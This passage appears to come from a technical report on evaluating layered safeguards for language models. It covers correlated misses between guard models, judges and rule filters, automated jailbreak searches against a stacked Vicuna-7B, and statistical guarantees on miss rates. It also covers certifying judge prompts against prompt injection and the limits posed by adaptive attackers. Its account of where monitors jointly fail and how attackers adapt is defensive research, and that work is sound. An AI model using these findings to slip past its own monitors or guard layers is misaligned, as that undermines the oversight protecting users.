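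The two layers may find different items hard. If their values of θ differ, the covariance between them replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. For example, a keyword filter might do best on blunt requests and a guard model on subtle ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe negative covariance as even better than independence, because one version is then least likely to fail where the other is most likely to. Their review also concludes that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable for software, and that the actual dependence is hard to measure. Airbus used differently written software in several aircraft, but the aircraft's airworthiness certification did not rely on it.

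Another cause is a fault that affects both layers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protective barriers at particle-physics laboratories, gives the probability that two barriers both fail as

*q*_cc + (1 − *q*_cc) *q*₁*q*₂

where *q*_cc is the probability of a common cause that defeats both, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their separate failure probabilities otherwise. Suppose a stack's software shortens long texts before any layer reads them, and this removes the harmful part of 3% of harmful items. If each of two layers also misses 7.2% of the rest, each misses 10% in total and they miss 3.5% together. Halving both of the 7.2% rates by retraining would only bring the joint rate down to 3.1%.

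Shared training data can have a similar effect. If the training set lacks examples of some kind of harm, or mislabels them as harmless, every layer trained on it is likely to miss that kind of harm. Layers can also share an underlying model. Two probes on the same model's activations both depend on what those activations represent, and a guard model fine-tuned from the same base model may have the same blind spots.

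Kuncheva and Whitaker found that general measures of diversity are poor guides for choosing layers. They built 14,700 teams of three classifiers for diagnosing breast tumours and compared ten measures of diversity with how much each team improved on its best member. No rank correlation was above 0.47, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value there. Another experiment used teams of nine neural networks to classify speech sounds and measured "double fault", the share of items that two classifiers both get wrong, averaged over pairs. Double fault had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the majority vote. For a two-layer stack that blocks an item when either layer flags it, double fault on items that should be blocked is the stack's miss rate.

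### Judges overlap more with each other than with fixed rules

Yang measured these overlaps for monitors that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a monitor should have blocked. The stack had four language-model judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1.1% as the expected share missed by both, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions), and the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4%. The rule layer and one of those judges both missed 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their rates.

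Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's geometric average miss rate, that would give the same joint miss rate. The formula is ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate). Two layers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.3, count as ln 0.037 / ln 0.10 = 1.43 layers. If reviews count as misses, any two of Yang's judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. A fifth judge, from a third company, overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company did.

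These results support combining different kinds of layer, but not multiplying their miss rates by default. Yang had planned a formal test of whether the rule layer and the judges were independent, but seven joint misses were too few to establish it. On another team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most items, the misses of the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody adapted attacks to the layers in these tests, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid them.

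A layer also has to be good enough for its independence to matter. The rule layer missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which its rules didn't cover, so it would let through about half of what its partner missed. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (with reviews counted as misses). But when Yang added the improved rule layer to stacks of three judges, the stacks missed exactly the same actions as with the old one, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

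### A test of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that studies of stacks often mix up:

| Question | What the test holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when attackers target each one separately? | The request; the wording differs for each safeguard |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? | The exact prompt |
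| How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | Only the request and the stack; the attack targets all the safeguards together |

Only the second question is about the correlation in the two-layer formula. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others, because one safeguard may easily catch wording that gets past another, and combining the safeguards can change the input each one receives.

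Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model. Five could block a prompt or response: a likelihood filter, a statistic for detecting odd tokens, a guard model, and two probes at different depths in the model. The other two changed how the model responded. One added a system prompt encouraging refusal, and the other ran the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returned an answer from the majority. They then used an automated search to look for wordings that would make 100 harmful requests succeed, first against the unprotected model and then against each safeguard. They ran everything three times.

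For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, correlations across requests ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two separate runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is less than the difference of up to 0.094 among the baseline's own three estimates.

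Difficulty explains most of the correlation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed took account of how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% reduction. A second method, which fits a difficulty level to each request, attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. The share varies, so others can't assume the same figure. By the first method it was 34% on a second model, Llama-2-7B, and Yang's estimates for judges ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the shared underlying model to be a major cause, but they could not test this with their design because they would have needed to change the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

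### Correlation between layers that do nothing

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from one round of searches. The likelihood filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the user would have received the model's own response every time. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

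A comparison between layers therefore also needs results with no layers, to show which successful attacks each layer prevents. The block rate alone can overstate a layer's protection. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the harmful responses that got through were almost the same as with no protection (a correlation of 0.965), so nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

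### Calculated and measured rates for the whole stack

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared an attack on the assembled stack with an estimate from the separate attacks, in which a request counted as a success only if it had got past every safeguard individually. This estimate already allows for overlap between the safeguards. With all seven, both figures were about 2%, because the guard model stopped nearly everything, so they also ran the stack without it:

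| Attack success for the six safeguards without the guard model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests that got past all six separately | 47% |
| Assembled stack, measured | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

Multiplying the published rates gives 14%, which shows how inaccurate multiplication can be. Much of the gap between 47% and 57% probably comes from luck in the search, though Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between the safeguards.

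The search succeeds on somewhat different requests each time, so fewer requests will succeed in every one of several runs than in a single run. It succeeded on 74% of requests against the unprotected model. With a correlation of 0.620 between runs, the two-layer formula gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% for requests that succeed in both of two runs. A composed estimate would therefore be about seven points too low even if both layers did nothing. For example, the likelihood filter and the odd-token statistic blocked almost nothing, and their composed estimate was 65% while the measured rate was 72%. A rough calculation from the fitted difficulty levels suggests that six runs against the unprotected model would all succeed on only about half of the requests, which is close to the 47% in the table.

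The evidence of interaction is much stronger for false refusals, because the researchers used 100 fixed harmless prompts and no search. When they tested the safeguards separately, 60 of the prompts were refused under at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and the count was the same in all three runs. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the refusal rate composed from the layers' separate rates was 90%, while the stack's measured rate was 99.5%.

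The two safeguards that change how the model responds are the likely reason. With the system prompt added and the prompt itself altered, the model refused requests that it would have answered under either change alone. Assuming that the safeguards act independently would have given 81% on the first set, which is close to the measured 83% only by coincidence. The safeguards' separate refusals overlapped a lot, which lowered the total, but the interactions added more refusals than the overlap removed.

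These figures can't be carried over to current production stacks. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and the tests used one set of 100 harmful requests, each made in a single message. The method also works poorly for strong defences. On Llama-2, the search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. Even a single layer's miss rate depended on the attack. The guard model missed 3% of attacks from the first search and 19% from a second automated search that tried about a thirtieth as many candidates.

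### How grading errors affect the calculation

Joint miss rates are sensitive to labeling errors, because one wrong "harmless" label removes a request from the list of those that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether each attack had succeeded, and its label changed in 4.7% of cases when they gave it the same response twice. Such changes can make two layers seem to differ when they released an identical response. The researchers therefore had the model grade each distinct response five times and used the majority label wherever that response appeared.

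The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of these to be successful attacks, so counting all 240 as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were cases where the grader's five votes were split or it had declined to judge. The automated grading found 69% of the attacks the researcher labelled successful, and the researcher agreed with 85% of the successes it marked. Both figures would probably be higher for ordinary responses. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline correlation from 0.620 to 0.594 and didn't change the conclusion about pairs. It also raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 points for some safeguards, which matters when a developer is comparing safeguards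 only a few points apart.

### When a calculation is enough

A developer can calculate a stack's miss rate exactly if its layers only read text and flag it. The developer runs every layer on the same unseen items, records each verdict, and applies the stack's rule for combining them. If two layers each miss 40 of 400 harmful items, and 15 of those items are missed by both, a stack that blocks on either flag misses 15, or 3.75%. This calculation requires no assumption about how the layers' misses are correlated. If the stack uses a weighted sum, the developer has to record the layers' scores instead of their verdicts. For a cascade, the developer also has to record which items the first layer would have escalated and give each layer the same text it would receive in the real stack.

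If the developer has only each layer's separate miss rate on the same population of harmful items, they can justify only bounds on the stack's miss rate. With miss rates of 3% and 20%, a stack that blocks on either flag misses at most 3%, and one that blocks only on both misses between 20% and 23%. If the rates come from different benchmarks, these bounds don't apply, because each layer could have a different miss rate on the other's benchmark.

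If a layer changes what another part of the system receives, for example by rewriting a prompt or adding instructions, the stack's miss rate can only be measured by testing the assembled stack. The same is true when layers share a time limit and a slow layer can cause another to be skipped. Any claim about attackers who adapt also requires testing the assembled stack, because they will search for wording that defeats the layers together, and attacking each layer separately doesn't measure how easy such wording is to find.

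Even for layers that only read and flag, it is worth running the assembled stack on a few hundred of the recorded items and comparing its decisions with the calculated ones. They should match on every item. A mismatch means the calculation has left something out, such as a different text-length limit or a layer that sometimes fails to run.

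## What guarantee can a finite test give about misses?

A stack that catches every harmful example in a test may still miss new ones. A developer can only claim an upper bound on the miss rate from a finite test, meaning a rate the stack is unlikely to exceed on harmful examples of the same kind. The bound depends on how many harmful examples the test contained, how closely related they are, and how accurately the grader labelled them. Adding harmless examples doesn't tighten the bound, because only harmful examples can be missed.

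### The bound after zero misses

Suppose a stack's true miss rate is *p*, and a developer tests it on *n* independent harmful examples from one population. The stack catches each with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

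upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

To claim a miss rate under 1%, the developer needs 0.99ⁿ to be below 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, that takes 299 examples. Claiming a rate under 0.1% takes about ten times as many.

| Harmful examples, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For a quick estimate, the bound is about 3/*n*.

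The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated tests. If the true miss rate were 1% or more, at most 5% of tests with 299 examples would show no misses. A test with no misses does not mean there is a 95% probability that the stack's miss rate is under 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely a low miss rate was before the test.

A stack that meets the target can easily fail a zero-miss test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 examples. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

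### Allowing for a few misses

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies the same reasoning to a test with *k* misses. It is the value of *p* at which a test would produce *k* or fewer misses only 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* examples from *n*. The answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which statistical software can compute directly.

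If a stack misses 3 of 300 harmful examples, the measured miss rate is 1% and the upper bound is 2.6%. In the earlier example of dividing 600 harmful examples, the measured rate would typically be 5% under both plans, but the upper bounds would differ. The four-way split would typically give 6 misses in 120 test examples, with an upper bound of 9.6%. The plan that left 360 examples for testing would typically give 18 misses, with an upper bound of 7.3%.

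A larger test can allow some misses and still support the same claim. To claim a miss rate under 1%, the developer needs 473 examples if the stack misses one, 628 if it misses two and 773 if it misses three. A good stack is more likely to pass the larger test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has a 46% chance of missing no more than 3 of 773 examples, about twice its chance of passing the zero-miss test.

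The developer has to choose the test size before seeing results. Suppose a stack misses one of 299 examples, and the developer adds 174 more to reach 473, planning to claim success if the stack misses none of the new ones. Under this procedure, a stack with a true miss rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, rather than 5%.

### When the examples are related

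The formulas apply only to independent examples. If 300 test prompts come from 30 templates, with ten wordings of each, a stack that catches one wording of a template will probably catch the others. The usual correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 examples are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If the stack misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

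This effective sample size is an approximation, and the exact bound depends on how misses cluster. If the stack catches every wording of most templates but misses about half the wordings of a few, the bound is 5.0%. If difficulty varies more smoothly across templates, with the same correlation (the beta-binomial model), the bound is 3.4%.

Adding wordings of the same templates helps very little. Doubling the test to 600 prompts, with 20 wordings per template, would raise the effective size only from 55 to 57. Spreading the original 300 prompts over 60 templates would raise it to 100.

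A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The developer has to estimate it from earlier versions of the stack that did miss some examples, or use a method that doesn't need it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) describes two such methods. It studies AI agents that call tools, such as a program that sends email, and sets limits on how often malicious text may change an argument of the call, such as the recipient. Arguments from the same run of an agent may be correlated, so the developer can either keep one at random from each run or treat the whole run as a single example that fails if any argument fails. Applied to the 30 templates, the second method gives 30 independent examples and an upper bound of 9.5%.

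The miss rate for one rare kind of harm can also be high even when the overall miss rate is bounded. If a category makes up a share *s* of harmful items and the overall miss rate is at most α, the category's miss rate could be as high as α/*s*. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 12% of arguments determined where an action went, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments would allow violations in about 8% of these. On one benchmark with a limit of 10%, a threshold for whole tool calls kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked argument that determined where an action went.

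The remedy is a separate bound for each category, which requires examples from each category. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 arguments containing passwords or other credentials, which could support a bound of about 3% but not 1%. They combined this category with two others, so their formal guarantee covers the combined group, not credentials alone.

### When the grader is wrong

Labelling errors can matter more than chance when the miss rate is low. Suppose 1,000 test items carry the label "harmful", but 30 of them are really harmless. The stack misses 5 of the 970 harmful ones and correctly releases the 30 harmless ones. The test counts 35 misses, giving a measured rate of 3.5% and an upper bound of 4.6% for a stack that missed about 0.5%. (The numbers in this section are invented.)

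The opposite mistake, labeling a harmful response harmless, is more dangerous. Suppose all 1,000 items are harmful and the stack releases 30 of them, but the grader labels 20 of those 30 harmless, an error on only 2% of the items. The test then counts 10 misses among 980 items, with an upper bound of 1.7%, although the stack missed 3%. Such errors could easily happen, because a harmful response subtle enough to get past the stack may also get past the grader. Collecting more examples with the same grader would bring the bound closer to the measured miss rate of about 1%, not the true 3%.

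Even a few grading errors can invalidate a very low limit on the miss rate. If the stack seems to catch all 2,995 harmful examples but the grader overlooked three misses, the correct limit is 0.26%, not 0.1%. Automated graders are far less accurate than that. The one Alotaibi and Ahmed used gave a different label in 4.7% of cases when it graded the same response twice.

The labels on released items matter most, and a good stack releases so few of the test items that a person can read them all, whichever label the grader gave them. Reviewing only the apparent misses would bias the result, since it can remove misses but never add any. Labeling errors among the flagged items matter much less, because they change only the denominator of the miss rate. If 30 of the 970 flagged items turned out to be harmless, the miss rate would go from 30 in 1,000 to 30 in 970, or from 3.0% to 3.1%.

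### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The bounds so far apply to a frozen stack. Developers can also account for this uncertainty when they choose a threshold, using the harmful examples in the calibration set.

Setting the threshold so that the stack misses exactly the allowed share of harmful calibration items does not guarantee that its true miss rate is within the limit. With 300 harmful items and a limit of 5%, the stack would miss the 15 with the lowest scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method on 1,000 data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit, and cross-validation did no better.

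They propose a stricter rule based on Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the more serious kind of error and minimises the other. For a safety stack it works as follows:

1. Score *n* harmful calibration items that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. For each *k*, consider the threshold that misses the *k* lowest-scoring items. The probability that its true miss rate exceeds the limit α is at most the probability of *k* or fewer misses in *n* independent tries, each with miss probability α.
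3. Choose the largest *k* for which this probability is at most 5%.

With 300 items and a limit of 5%, the largest such *k* is 8, so the threshold goes at the ninth-lowest score. The rule works for any kind of score and needs no assumption about its distribution.

The calibration set can be smallest when *k* = 0, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. This is the same as the zero-miss condition, so the developer needs at least 59 harmful items for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the most extreme score can't satisfy the condition, no other score can. With exactly 59 items for the 5% limit, the threshold would equal the lowest harmful score, like the "pessimistic" threshold described earlier, so it would depend on a single example. More training data may help the layers separate the classes, but it doesn't reduce the number of calibration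 items needed.

The guarantee can be weak when the important class is rare. In one test, Tong and colleagues used records for predicting state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 cases preceded one. They used half of the 60 for training and half for setting the threshold. They judged it reasonable to limit missed killings to 20%, with 90% probability, while accepting false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

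Label errors also affect the threshold. Harmless items wrongly labelled harmful tend to have low scores, so they push the threshold down and cause extra false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the original rule is too conservative with this kind of mislabelled data, and derives a correction that picks a less extreme score as the threshold.

### Conformal risk control

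A second method limits the miss rate on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting for which

(*n* × average loss on the calibration set + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one item. The added *B* treats the next, unseen item as the worst case. For misses, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so the condition becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. With 300 harmful items and a limit of 5%, the stack may miss 14 of them.

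The proof assumes that the calibration items and the next item are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The next item is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 items. So if a setting keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 within the limit, the expected loss on the next item is also within the limit.

The average runs over the random choice of the calibration set as well as the next item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. A developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it produces can have a true miss rate above the limit. The table compares the methods for 300 harmful calibration items and a limit of 5%, assuming no tied scores:

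| Method | Calibration items missed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the limit on the calibration set | 15 | 5.3% | 57% |
| Conformal risk control | 14 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson rule | 8 | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread in their experiments. In one, they set the threshold of a program that marks growths in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the growths' pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had a rate above 10%.

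Conformal risk control needs fewer examples than the Clopper-Pearson bound because it limits only the average miss rate. With zero misses, 99 harmful items are enough to limit that average to 1%. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the same result is 3.0%.

The method also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss on any item. A single threshold meets this condition, because lowering it never adds misses. A cascade may violate it if the first layer can both block and release items and the second layer releases some that the first would have blocked. Without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Two newer papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with stability, which means, roughly, that adding one calibration item barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone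 Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a fixed grid of settings, provided the calibration set is large enough for the grid's size.

### Learn-then-Test

A developer with two thresholds to set, or several versions of a judge's instructions, needs a guarantee that covers the whole search. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate setting as a separate statistical test:

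1. Fix a list of *N* candidates before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, calculate the probability of a result at least this good if its true miss rate were just at the limit α.
3. Keep the candidates for which this probability is at most δ/*N*, where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%.
4. Choose any of those, for instance the one with the fewest false alarms.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the final list has a true miss rate within the limit. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even if the choice is based on the same calibration data.

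The Bonferroni correction divides δ by *N* to compensate for the number of chances to be wrong. Without it, at least one candidate will pass with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ if all *N* are just outside the limit and their results are independent (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). That probability is 64% for 20 candidates and δ = 5%.

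With this correction, the number of harmful examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. A candidate with no misses needs 299 harmful examples to show a miss rate under 1% if it is the only candidate, 597 if it is one of 20, and 895 if it is one of 400. Testing every combination of 20 values for each of two thresholds would produce 400 candidates.

Developers can avoid the correction when they know in advance which candidates are safest. In fixed-sequence testing, they test the settings one at a time at the full δ, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. They must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. For a single threshold and a fine grid of values, this gives practically the same answer as the Neyman-Pearson rule.

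| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson rule | Calibration and future harmful items are independent and come from one population | With probability 95%, the true miss rate is within the limit |
| Conformal risk control | Exchangeability; a stricter setting never adds misses | The miss rate is within the limit on average over calibration sets |
| Learn-then-Test | Independent items from one population; candidates fixed in advance | With probability 95%, every candidate that passes is within the limit |

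All three require the layers to be frozen and not trained on the calibration items. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes this explicit for conformal risk control by holding the trained model fixed and assuming exchangeability given its training data.

### Certifying a judge's instructions

A language-model judge that returns only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) vary its instructions. They look for instructions that let through as many harmless items as possible while keeping the miss rate within a limit with 90% probability.

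Jawad and colleagues used four data sets. Two contain prompt injections. BIPIA has instructions hidden in documents, and the smaller Deepset has direct attacks in a user's message. The other two contain responses that leak a confidential system prompt or private information. They split each set at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing. This gave 301, 903 and 294 attacks for BIPIA, and 58, 149 and 55 for Deepset. The certification set serves as a calibration set.

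Their first procedure, CPS, is a direct use of Learn-then-Test:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training set and run an automatic prompt optimizer on each, which produces 20 candidate sets of instructions.
2. Run the judge with each candidate on the certification attacks, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound with an error probability of 10%/20 = 0.5%.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is within the limit.
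4. Of those, choose the one that passes the most harmless certification items. If none is left, return nothing.

The second, CRISP, keeps writing new candidates in response to the results. Each of its 20 rounds can produce two rewrites: one revises a certified candidate to block fewer harmless items, and the other revises an uncertified candidate to miss fewer attacks. The rewriting model receives examples of mistakes only from the training set. Because later candidates depend on earlier results, ordinary Learn-then-Test no longer applies, so CRISP queries the certification attacks through a version of the reusable holdout. It doesn't use the harmless certification items until the final choice.

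These are the results for BIPIA with GPT-4o mini as the judge, on the held-out test set:

| Limit on misses | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless items passed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |

The original instructions missed 60% of the attacks and passed 90% of the harmless items. In all 12 injection settings (two data sets, two judges and three limits), every certified candidate stayed within its limit on the test set. The same was true for the two sets of responses, which Jawad and colleagues tested only at a 30% limit. CRISP certified at least one candidate in every injection setting, while CPS certified none in 4 of them.

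Small certification sets explain some of CPS's failures. Under a 10% limit, a candidate could miss at most 5 of Deepset's 149 attacks (3.4%), compared with about 67 of BIPIA's 903 (7.4%).

One test split can't show whether a 90% guarantee holds, so Jawad and colleagues also repeated CRISP on 50 random redraws of BIPIA. With a miss-rate limit of 20%, it certified a candidate in 49 redraws, and all 49 candidates stayed within the limit on the test data. With a limit of 30%, it certified a candidate in all 50, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The average miss rates were only 9% and 15%, so the procedure was much stricter than necessary. The redraws came from one pool and overlapped, so they are weaker evidence than 50 new data sets would be.

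The individual test results are also uncertain. On Deepset, CRISP with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge missed 2 of 55 test attacks (4%) at the 10% limit. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 11%, so the test alone couldn't have established that the rate was within the limit. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates before splitting the data but don't report grouping related attacks. If many attacks share a template, the certification sets contain fewer independent examples than their total size.

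The limits and false alarm rates are both high for a production stack. At the strictest limit, CRISP with GPT-4o mini blocked 42% of BIPIA's harmless items. The procedure would work at a limit of 1%, but with 20 candidates it would need at least 528 certification attacks, even if the judge missed none.

### Certifying a cascade layer by layer

A cascade's miss rate is the sum of the shares of harmful items that each layer releases, so a developer can divide the total allowed miss rate among the layers. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to question answering. Its cascade has three language models, ordered from least to most expensive. Each model returns its answer if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the question on. The method limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

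The procedure uses separate data for each step:

1. On 255 construction questions, build up to eight candidate cascades. Each divides the total limit differently between the three models and has its own confidence thresholds.
2. On 1,000 selection questions, choose the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. Run the chosen cascade on three certification sets of 318, 318 and 384 questions, one set per model. A model passes if (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is within its share of the limit, where *m* is the number of wrong answers it returned and *n* is the size of its set.
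4. Use the cascade only if all three models pass. Otherwise, switch to a fallback chosen beforehand.

Sun and colleagues report their main results at a total error limit of 45%, which is very loose by safety standards. The cascade passed on all three benchmarks, with error rates of 16.7%, 23.7% and 35.0% on 300 test questions. With the limit at 30%, it failed on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, because the first two models each returned about 2 to 2.5 times as many errors as their shares of the limit allowed. The middle model alone was more accurate and cost less than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks.

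The MMLU result also raises doubts about exchangeability. On the certification sets, the three models' error shares add up to about 40%, but the error rate on the test set was 16.7%. With 300 test questions, chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the test questions were probably easier. A gap in the other direction could have broken the guarantee. On the other two benchmarks, the figures agree closely.

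A safety stack can directly use the same separation of construction, selection and certification. It can also divide the limit among its layers, because exactly one layer releases each missed harmful item. The treatment of fallbacks would have to change, because Sun and colleagues count no error when the cascade uses a fallback answer, even if that answer is wrong. In a safety stack, the fallback would have to block the item or send it to a person, or its releases would have to count as misses.

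The guarantee limits only the average error over all runs of the procedure, counting runs that fail certification as zero, so a stack that passes can still exceed the limit. For example, a stack with a true miss rate of 2% might be tested against a limit of 1% on a single certification set of 99 harmful items. It passes only if it catches all 99, which happens 13.5% of the time. The average error is then 0.135 × 2% = 0.27%, well within the limit, but every stack that passed and went into use would miss 2% of harmful items.

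Certifying layers separately also makes a cascade less likely to pass. Suppose a two-layer cascade misses 1% of harmful items, with each layer releasing half of those, and the total limit is 2%. If the developer certifies each layer on 300 items with a limit of 1%, each may release at most two, and both will pass about 65% of the time. If the developer instead tests the whole cascade on all 600 items, the cascade may miss at most 11 and will pass about 98% of the time. A developer who mainly wants to know which layer needs work can certify the whole cascade and record which layer released each missed item.

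### Attackers and exchangeability

The main objection to all these guarantees is that attackers don't produce random samples. They try variations, keep the ones that get through and share them, so the attacks a stack faces after release depend on what it misses. Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of attacks. Sun and colleagues leave the case of changing data to future work.

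Rahman and colleagues give the standard formula for how much a change in population can raise the miss rate. If a threshold has an expected miss rate of at most α on the original population, its expected miss rate on a new one is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two populations. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two populations. If 10% of future attacks are of a completely new kind and the other 90% are like the old ones, a guaranteed miss rate of at most 1% rises to at most 11%. The formula helps only if the developer can put an upper limit on the distance, and nobody knows in advance how many attacks will be new.

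In one experiment by Rahman and colleagues, attackers stopped copying their chosen text word for word into the material an agent read. A simple comparison method used a single threshold, set on the old attacks with a limit of 2%. On the new attacks, it let through 4.8% of violations on average and 60% in the worst case. When the researchers recalibrated their own method on the new attacks, violations fell to 0.04%, but the method also changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments. The detector could now barely tell violations from harmless arguments, so calibration could keep violations down only by changing or blocking nearly everything.

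Reweighting the calibration examples to resemble future ones can restore a guarantee in some cases, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* includes such an extension. The developer would need to know how much more or less common each kind of attack will become. Reweighting can't account for an attack that doesn't appear in the calibration set.

The limit applies to single items, so repeated attempts are a problem even if the population stays the same. Jawad and colleagues gave a simulated attacker up to 100 variations of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, and counted a success if the judge allowed any of them. When the judge used instructions from an ordinary prompt optimizer, the attacker succeeded on about 80% of the attacks. When it used the CRISP instructions certified at 10%, the attacker succeeded on no more than 7%. This is encouraging, but those instructions also blocked 42%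 of harmless items, and 2 successes in 30 give an upper bound of about 20% on the attacker's success rate.

A guarantee is still useful for the attacks it covers. Many people who misuse a model will copy a known jailbreak instead of inventing one, so a recent sample of known attacks may represent what they try fairly well. The guarantee also rules out luck and the developer's search over many versions as explanations for a good result. If a stack fails to meet the limit on misses for known attacks, that is strong evidence against it, since there is little reason to expect it to do better against people who are trying to defeat it.

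To bound the success rate of adaptive attacks, a developer can treat each tester, rather than each prompt, as one example. The developer recruits testers, gives each a fixed time to attack the frozen stack, and records whether they succeed. If 59 testers work independently and none gets through, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5% for people with similar skill, time and access. Testers can adapt their prompts freely because the bound relies on assumptions about how the testers are chosen, not about the prompts they write.

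## How have developers tested the stacks they deploy?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed tests of stacks that protect their models. Both companies run their layers on fixed collections of harmful text. Anthropic also pays people to attack the whole stack, and it judges its newest system mainly by how often they succeed.
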